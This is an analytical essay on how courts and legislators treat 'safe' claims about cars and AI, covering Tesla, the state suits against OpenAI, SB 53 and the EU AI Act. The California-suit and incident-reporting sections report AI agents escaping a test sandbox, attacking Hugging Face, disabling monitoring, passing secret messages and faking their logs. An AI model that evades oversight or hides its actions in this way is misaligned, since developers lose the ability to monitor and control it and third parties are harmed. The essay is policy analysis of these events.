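The closest thing to a ruling on a label concerns Tesla. For about a decade, the company used the name "Autopilot" for features that steer and brake while the driver keeps watch. In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with that name and with "Full Self-Driving Capability".

Tesla's defenders have long pointed out, correctly, that an aircraft's autopilot doesn't replace the pilot either, but most car buyers have never flown a plane and may not know this. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five driver assistance systems without saying who made them. It found that 48% thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel with a system called "Autopilot", compared with 33% or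 fewer for each of the other four names.

In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative judge's decision that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were both misleading. The judge considered "Full Self-Driving Capability" plainly false, because the cars needed a driver's constant attention. She found "Autopilot" more ambiguous, but thought the ambiguity let Tesla mislead buyers and still deny doing so. Tesla's warnings that drivers had to stay alert did not change the outcome for either name. Tesla complained that no customer had come forward to report a problem, but a regulator normally has to show only that a claim is likely to mislead.

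The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using the name "Autopilot". In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing, and it did not suspend either licence. Tesla had already added the word "Supervised" to the name of its more advanced system. Changing the name was the quickest way to comply, as it was for the funds that dropped "sustainable", and cars already on the road kept their software.

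The judge's reasoning contrasts with the shareholders' case against Tesla, in which the appeals court read Elon Musk's statements together with their qualifications and ruled for the company. A careful investor is supposed to read the warnings, but the DMV gave more weight to the name because a car buyer may remember little else.

The decision is only a partial precedent for "safe". "Autopilot" suggests that the car drives without help, and a regulator can check whether it does. California also has rules against advertising a car as autonomous when it is not, and the engineers' scale that defines "Level 4" helps to settle which cars are autonomous. No comparable scale exists for a safe chatbot. But the decision shows that a company can be held liable for a name even if the name also has an innocent meaning.

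People who sue after a crash have more to prove. Genesis Mendoza-Martinez died in California in February 2023 when his Tesla, with Autopilot engaged, hit a parked fire engine. His family alleges that he trusted the car to drive itself because of what Tesla and Musk had said about it. To prove fraud, they have to show that particular statements influenced what he believed and did, which is difficult now that he is dead.

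### "Safe" chatbots

The suits against chatbot makers are the first in which states have challenged the word "safe". On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Florida sues OpenAI over safety concerns* (2026). In the Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of "falsely assuring the public that ChatGPT is safe to use" when it knew that the chatbot often gave false or dangerous information. The state also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

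Florida points to advertising aimed at families, including a LinkedIn post about how ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe by default. It also quotes OpenAI's own definition of safety, "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones", which comes close to what Stevenson called a persuasive definition. A parent who hears that a product is safe expects it not to hurt her child. Under OpenAI's definition, safety is something the company does, so the company can practise it diligently and the product can still hurt somebody.

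The complaint contains two arguments about the word "safe". One is that ChatGPT is not safe because it has given people advice on suicide and violence. To accept this, a judge would have to decide how many dangerous answers, among the enormous number ChatGPT produces, make the claim of safety false. People don't usually call a kitchen knife or a car "unsafe" merely because someone gets hurt with it, and OpenAI can argue the same about ChatGPT.

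The other argument is that OpenAI did less safety work than it claimed. According to Florida, OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week instead of the months required so that it could launch a day before Google released a rival. OpenAI had also promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling future AI, but allegedly gave the team 1 to 2%. A court could check both allegations against schedules and computing records without deciding how safe a chatbot must be. They resemble the SEC's findings about Goldman's unfinished questionnaires and seem more likely to succeed. However, Florida took much of this from press reports and former employees' accounts, and OpenAI has defended its safety mechanisms.

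Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from "continuing to misrepresent ChatGPT as safe", according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* by the privacy group EPIC. Such an order would be hard to apply, because OpenAI would not know what it had to fix before it could call ChatGPT safe again. The Amsterdam court refused to ban similar KLM advertisements in future partly for this reason. A judge in Florida could instead order OpenAI to disclose particular risks or describe its testing accurately.

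On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, centred her case on the word "safe", saying that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The company replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. A court could test whether the protections are industry-leading if somebody compared them with those of other chatbots. That no system can be perfect is a reasonable point about what "safe" can mean, but OpenAI would have a stronger case if its advertisements had also said so.

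The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. Such suits often end without a ruling, and a settlement with OpenAI could change how ChatGPT treats teenagers without a court deciding whether the company was entitled to call it safe.

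A Florida mother sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, including a claim of deceptive practices. That claim relied partly on chatbots that had presented themselves as real people, one of them as a licensed therapist, which almost anyone would consider a false statement of fact. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial.

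Developers still use these words. When a group of state attorneys general began investigating OpenAI in June 2026, a spokesperson said the company works "to safely bring its benefits to people in a responsible way", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). An American judge would probably treat that statement as puffery.

### California's suit against OpenAI

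California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over how it runs its experiments, not over how ChatGPT answers teenagers. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two legal claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. Unfair competition in California covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, including misleading the public. Public nuisance means interference with rights that a whole community shares.

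The deception claim concerns OpenAI's assurances about its procedures. California says OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments strong enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and broke its own internal policies.

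These points do not all have the same standing:

| Point | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experimental OpenAI models got past controls and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI acknowledged this in an August report |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | California says that OpenAI admitted this to its investigators |
| OpenAI has told the public about only 27 such incidents | California alleges this |
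| Assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading | California alleges this |
| OpenAI broke its own policies | California alleges this |
| OpenAI broke the law | No court has ruled |

The attack alone does not prove that the assurances were false, since good safeguards can still fail. California's account of how OpenAI found out is more damaging. The state says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. If hundreds of agents could attack another company for more than two days without anyone at OpenAI noticing, that is hard to reconcile with the claim of "robust monitoring".

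Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words. "Robust" is vague, and OpenAI could argue that it never promised to catch everything. A statement that staff watched every test, or that the test environment had no route to the internet, would be much easier to disprove. The public cannot be misled by an internal policy it has never heard of, so California needs to show that OpenAI published its policies or said that it followed them. The SEC did not need to show this against Goldman and DWS because it has a separate rule on written policies.

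OpenAI might also object that it was talking about research, not advertising a product. Nike tried a similar defence after a Californian sued it over public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the state's supreme court held that those statements could count as commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own business to people who might buy its shoes. The case settled before a court decided whether the statements were true. The precedent should help California, since customers can't inspect OpenAI's test environment, just as Nike's customers couldn't inspect a shoe factory in Vietnam.

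OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single the company out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He told Boone that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI has also said that the July incident did not affect its customers' data.

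The first point does not answer the accusation of deception, because if every laboratory has trouble controlling its agents, each has reason to be careful about what it promises. But Pusateri's remark about the reports raises a difficulty. Boone notes that California uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including its admission in October that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. A rival that published nothing would have given the state less to quote. California replies that OpenAI has not been open at all. The state says the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident.

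The gap between 80 incidents and 27 is California's best evidence for that reply, but the strength of that evidence depends on what counts as losing control. An agent that reads one forbidden web page and an agent that breaks into a government database might each count as one incident. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI left out trivial incidents or embarrassing ones until someone publishes the list.

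California wants a judge to order changes and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 incidents, the penalty would be at most $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted people who received a misleading assurance, 100,000 Californians would bring the maximum to $500 million. Judges have some freedom in how they count violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, after the trial judge had counted individual communications.

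The nuisance claim could matter more than the money. A judge can find a nuisance without deciding that any statement was false, and can then order a company to remove the danger. California used nuisance law against former makers of lead paint, who eventually paid $305 million. A nuisance ruling here might require better test environments and closer monitoring. It would change conduct more directly than a ruling on advertising, but would not change the meaning of "safe".

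Six days after suing OpenAI, California Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated in his newsletter that the company had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No formal answer from OpenAI or court ruling seems to have been reported since.

### What developers tell investors

Developers also describe their safety work in securities filings, where the law is stricter. In November 2026, Anthropic said in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. Investors who buy those shares can sue over a materially false statement in the document without showing that the company lied or was reckless. Several of the claims against GM and Cruise failed because investors did not show either. The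 protection for predictions that helped GitLab does not cover initial public offerings.

Anthropic worded the statement carefully, giving its expectations about future models as one of the grounds. This makes it harder for an investor to argue that the company left out how it reached its view, an argument allowed by *Omnicare*, which was itself a case about a registration statement. It also gave readers more to examine than "we believe" alone.

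Developers have reason to reassure customers, who respond to reassurance, but to warn investors of everything that could go wrong, because those warnings help if shareholders sue. Suppose a developer advertises "our safest model yet" and warns in its registration statement that the model could cause serious harm in ways its tests would miss. Both statements might be true, but a parent choosing a chatbot for her son is unlikely to read the registration statement. The Tesla decision suggests that a consumer regulator would give more weight to the slogan.

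## What do the new AI laws require of a safety claim?

The states suing OpenAI rely mostly on laws that apply to businesses generally. Since January 2026, California has also had a law specifically for developers of the most capable AI models. It requires them to publish how they handle severe risks and forbids them to mislead the public about those risks. It does not define "safe", so each developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise developers that don't follow their own frameworks.

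### What SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the law's duties apply to large developers.

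A large developer must publish a framework on how it approaches ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages models it uses only internally. It must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model, which it can do in a system card.

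All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes a chatbot that gives bad advice to thousands of distressed teenagers in separate conversations, though their parents would probably call it unsafe.

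No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A chief executive who sincerely calls the weapons risk "low" without having looked at the test results would probably not meet the reasonableness requirement. If she had read the results and drawn a defensible conclusion, the exception would apply even if she turned out to be wrong.

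The state does not have to show that a customer relied on the statement or that an investor lost money. This removes some of the obstacles shareholders faced in the GM and Tesla cases. But the statement must still be capable of being false, so "we take catastrophic risk seriously" probably carries no more legal risk in California than it did before.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. They apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that misleads the public breaks the law but faces no penalty under it, though the attorney general could still try to sue under general consumer laws.

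Some people worry that the ban on misleading statements will lead developers to say less about catastrophic risk, to avoid misstating it. Large developers could do this in voluntary statements, such as executives' interviews, but they still have to publish a framework and risk summaries. This greenhushing argument therefore has less force here than it did for Canadian oil companies.

### What legislators took out

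State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his first attempt at an AI safety law, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

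The second bill started out milder and then shrank. An analysis of an earlier draft, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, describes yearly audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. These would have begun in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists what had changed by September:

| | Earlier versions | The law |
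|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Misleading statements | No exception for good faith | Exception if also reasonable |
| Some kinds of safety incident | Reportable without actual harm | Reportable only after actual harm |
| Risk assessments of internal models | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |

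*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Losing the audits probably matters most for safety claims, because nobody outside a developer now has to check whether it does what it said it would. The framework must describe the developer's approach to outside evaluation, but the committee notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

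### A framework that is easy to keep

Suppose two large developers, Larch and Alder, each release four models a year. Larch's framework promises outside testers 20 days with every model before release. Alder's says only that it "considers outside testing where appropriate". In a busy year Larch gives the testers 20 days with two models and 12 days with the other two. Alder uses no outside testers.

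Larch could owe up to $2 million because it broke its framework twice. Alder has complied with the law, although its models had no outside testing and Larch's had a total of 64 days.

SB 53 does not forbid a developer from weakening its framework, so Larch can avoid the problem next year by replacing "20 days" with "a period we consider sufficient" and publishing a justification. WisdomTree did much the same with its definition of fossil fuels.

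The fine is a fairly weak reason to promise less, because $1 million is under a day's revenue for even the smallest company in the "large" category. Bad publicity and investor lawsuits could cost far more. A detailed framework may also bring benefits, since some customers and employees prefer a developer that makes commitments. So the law does not make every developer write like Alder, but it adds a cost only for those that write like Larch.

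The first public accusations under SB 53 follow this pattern. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework. The company said the safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Whether or not OpenAI is right, the framework's ambiguous wording gave it a defence that clear wording would not have.

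The second accusation is that OpenAI did not follow its own framework for complying with the law. In the framework, published in May, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the system cards for OpenAI's next three major releases contained no tiers. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under an older framework, and had given GPT-6 Astra that framework's highest rating for hacking risk. According to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

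OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and that its newer framework explains how its existing practices fit legal requirements. If a court disagreed, it could find a violation by checking three documents for tiers, without considering whether any of the models was safe. The penalty could be $3 million if the court counted one violation per model, or $12 million if it counted one per missing tier. A company that had never promised tiers would owe nothing. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said of the developers' rules that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

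California does not seem to have sought a penalty under SB 53 so far. The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws instead. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### The incident nobody had to report

SB 53 also requires developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Jonathan Snow, an official from that office, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

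Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. None of these three applies here, because nobody was hurt and no one has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion.

The remaining kind is an incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". That exception applies only to incidents of deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it is narrower than KQED suggested in reporting that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

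Mission Local reports that outside investigators later found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That sounds much like deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring. The investigators published their findings in late August, after Snow spoke on 10 August. The state could still argue that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but the case for requiring a report looks stronger than it did at the hearing.

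Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He wrote both bills and so has an interest in saying this, but SB 1047 did give the state more ways to find out. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This closely describes the July attack, but it would not obviously cover agents that took over a developer's own computers.

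### What a company tells the state in private

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment of the models it uses internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The public will get only an anonymised yearly report on incidents, starting in January 2027.

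Even a confidential document can affect what a company may say in public. Suppose a developer's March summary states that its agents evaded monitoring in 40 of 2,000 internal tasks, and in May an executive tells a newspaper that "our monitoring catches every attempt". A judge who has both statements can see that they conflict without defining "safe". The summary also makes it hard for the company to claim that the executive spoke in good faith.

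The emergency office must let only staff with a specific need see the quarterly summaries. The law allows the office to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to other agencies but does not list the summaries among them, so the attorney general may have to ask the company for a summary. Companies must keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years. The law also protects employees who assess these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, so it does not protect them.

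Lawyers at Cooley, which analysed the "Level 4" ruling, call this a "dual misrepresentation risk". In its suit against OpenAI, California has already compared the incidents the company admitted to investigators with those it disclosed publicly. Such a comparison works only if the private account is honest, and Cruise hid part of its crash from some regulators too. A cautious developer could also respond by making its summaries as bland as its advertising.

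### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have required someone to judge the model itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. The rewrite removed the release ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law is still somewhat stricter than SB 53 on incidents and repeat offences, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

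The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
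|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety framework | The developer | The developer | The developer, usually following a code of practice |
| Who sees it | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The Commission's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
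| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

The code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it makes it easier for a developer to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must examine at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's May framework has the same four categories, so OpenAI seems to have included a list that European officials helped to write in a promise that California can enforce.

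Signatories still choose their own criteria for when a risk is acceptable. But they have to explain their reasoning to the AI Office, which can run its own tests on a model, demand changes and order the developer to withdraw it. In California the attorney general can only ask whether the developer followed its framework. Most of the European documents go to officials, however, so a buyer who wants to check a safety claim may learn more from the Californian ones.

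The code also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. This rule seems to fit the Hugging Face attack better than anything in SB 53, although it is unclear how far it applies to experimental models not sold in Europe.

### Should developers write their own rules?

The best argument for letting developers write the frameworks is that nobody else yet knows enough to do it. Scott Singer and colleagues make it in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. Governments face a dilemma, because acting early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed. The companies have much of the expertise, so SB 53 trusts them to design their own risk management and gives the state some means of checking it. What the state learns can then inform later laws. (One of the report's writers has since joined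 Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI, which partly illustrates where the expertise is.)

The food and advertising cases lend this some support. The FDA took about 30 years to replace its flawed definition of "healthy". Tests of AI models can become useless within months, so a benchmark written into law in 2025 might well be obsolete by now. Canada made the opposite mistake when it required an undefined "internationally recognized methodology" before anyone knew what would qualify.

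The laws are also flexible because the bills that passed were the ones close to what the industry already did. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". The California legislature noted in its findings that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Lauren Edelman found that judges deferred to procedures employers had invented, and SB 53 goes further by writing the industry's procedure into the statute.

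The strongest objection to SB 53 is that it lets the state find out whether developers keep their promises, but not whether the promises are any good. A buyer who hears that both Larch and Alder "comply with California's AI safety law" would reasonably assume they are about equally safe, so SB 53 could become a de facto label, as Article 8 did for European funds.

The two positions are compatible if the flexible period is temporary. When the USDA wrote the national organic standard, it could draw on years of experience with private and state standards. The Carnegie report itself says that SB 53 should not be the last law. The flexible approach is much harder to defend if evidence accumulates and nobody uses it to set a standard.

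### Standards from outside

California has started to build a system for outside audits of AI developers. In 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence, transparency and integrity. He also signed SB 813, which provides for the standards that auditors will apply.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes that bill as it stood in July, before the final text. A seven-member commission would include two people from AI businesses, an academic, representatives of workers and civil society, and the head of the state accountancy board and the attorney general, or their stand-ins. The commission would write minimum standards to test whether a model complies with state law, and advanced standards to test whether it goes well beyond the law and achieves "demonstrable outcomes".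 Auditors with enough expertise could become "independent verification organizations", which would assess models against the advanced standards.

For the claims that SB 53 covers, a minimum audit might add little. If the law requires a developer only to follow its own framework, an auditor checking compliance would pass Alder and fail Larch. An advanced standard could distinguish between them properly, because the auditor would have to assess whether a model's level of risk is "appropriate" for its uses, the people it affects and the harm it could do. But "appropriate" is nearly as open to dispute as "safe", and much would depend on the detailed criteria the commission set for it.

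Under the July version of the bill, failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a developer liable, and the commission would have to state that its standards do not endorse any model. Companies that pass an advanced assessment will probably advertise it anyway. An auditor could lose its registration over conflicts of interest, but the bill did not adopt Gujarat's remedy, in which the regulator chose and paid the auditors. Certifiers could therefore again face pressure to please their clients.

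On 18 November 2026 California Governor Newsom released recommendations that go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards" for all AI companies. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and use. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

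A baseline would directly address the problem of the cautious framework. If the state required 15 days of outside testing for every model, Alder would have broken the rule four times and Larch twice. Larch might then cut its promise from 20 days to 15, since companies often treat a minimum as a target. That seems acceptable if the minimum is a good one, but the number of days, though easy to count, is a poor measure of how thoroughly the testers looked.

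These recommendations are not law. Newsom leaves office in January, and *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Some developers also want outside checks. In a June essay that the committee quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a power to block models that fail. He compared AI models to aircraft, which regulators test before anyone may fly in them. Aviation regulators can draw on evidence from decades of crashes and reasonable agreement on what makes a plane unsafe, but AI regulators don't yet have either.

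### "Accurate" and "neutral"

While the states work to define "safe", the federal government has taken up two other labels. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In December he told the FTC to explain how the ban on deception applies to AI, especially when it overrides state laws that make developers alter truthful answers. The FTC proposed a policy statement in 2026 in response to that order.

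The theory is that users expect a model to give its most accurate answer, so a developer deceives them if it changes that answer to comply with a state anti-discrimination law. On this theory, federal law should override the state law. The December order used Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as its example.

The first difficulty is deciding what "accurate" means. Suppose 100 men and 100 women who were equally good at a job applied for it, and managers hired 30 of the men and 15 of the women. A model trained on those records will rate women about half as highly as men. Its ratings will accurately predict whom the managers would hire, but not who would do the job well. If the developer corrects the ratings, the model will get better at predicting job performance and worse at predicting the managers' choices. Calling the uncorrected ratings "truthful" therefore assumes that the model's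 purpose is to predict the managers' choices.

A second objection is that the FTC's own test for deception requires a practice to be misleading, and altering an answer does not necessarily mislead anyone. An employer who buys a hiring tool described by the seller as "adjusted to comply with discrimination law" has not been misled. The argument that altering answers is deceptive is stronger against a developer that advertises "unfiltered" or "neutral" answers and adjusts them without disclosing it, but the ordinary substantiation rules already cover that case.

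Opponents can also argue that a policy statement explains how an agency reads the law and cannot by itself override a state law. A court would have to agree that the federal ban on deception conflicts with the state law, and it would not have to follow the FTC's view. If officials began to decide which political answers count as neutral, developers would also have a serious free speech defence.

"Neutral" is probably even harder to define than "safe". Two people who disagree about abortion may agree that a chatbot should not explain how to make a poison, but they will not easily agree on what counts as a neutral answer about abortion. If developers had to support every reasonable meaning of "neutral", as Andrew Ferguson wanted IntelliVision to do for "bias", hardly any could use the word, and the government would struggle to certify a model as neutral.
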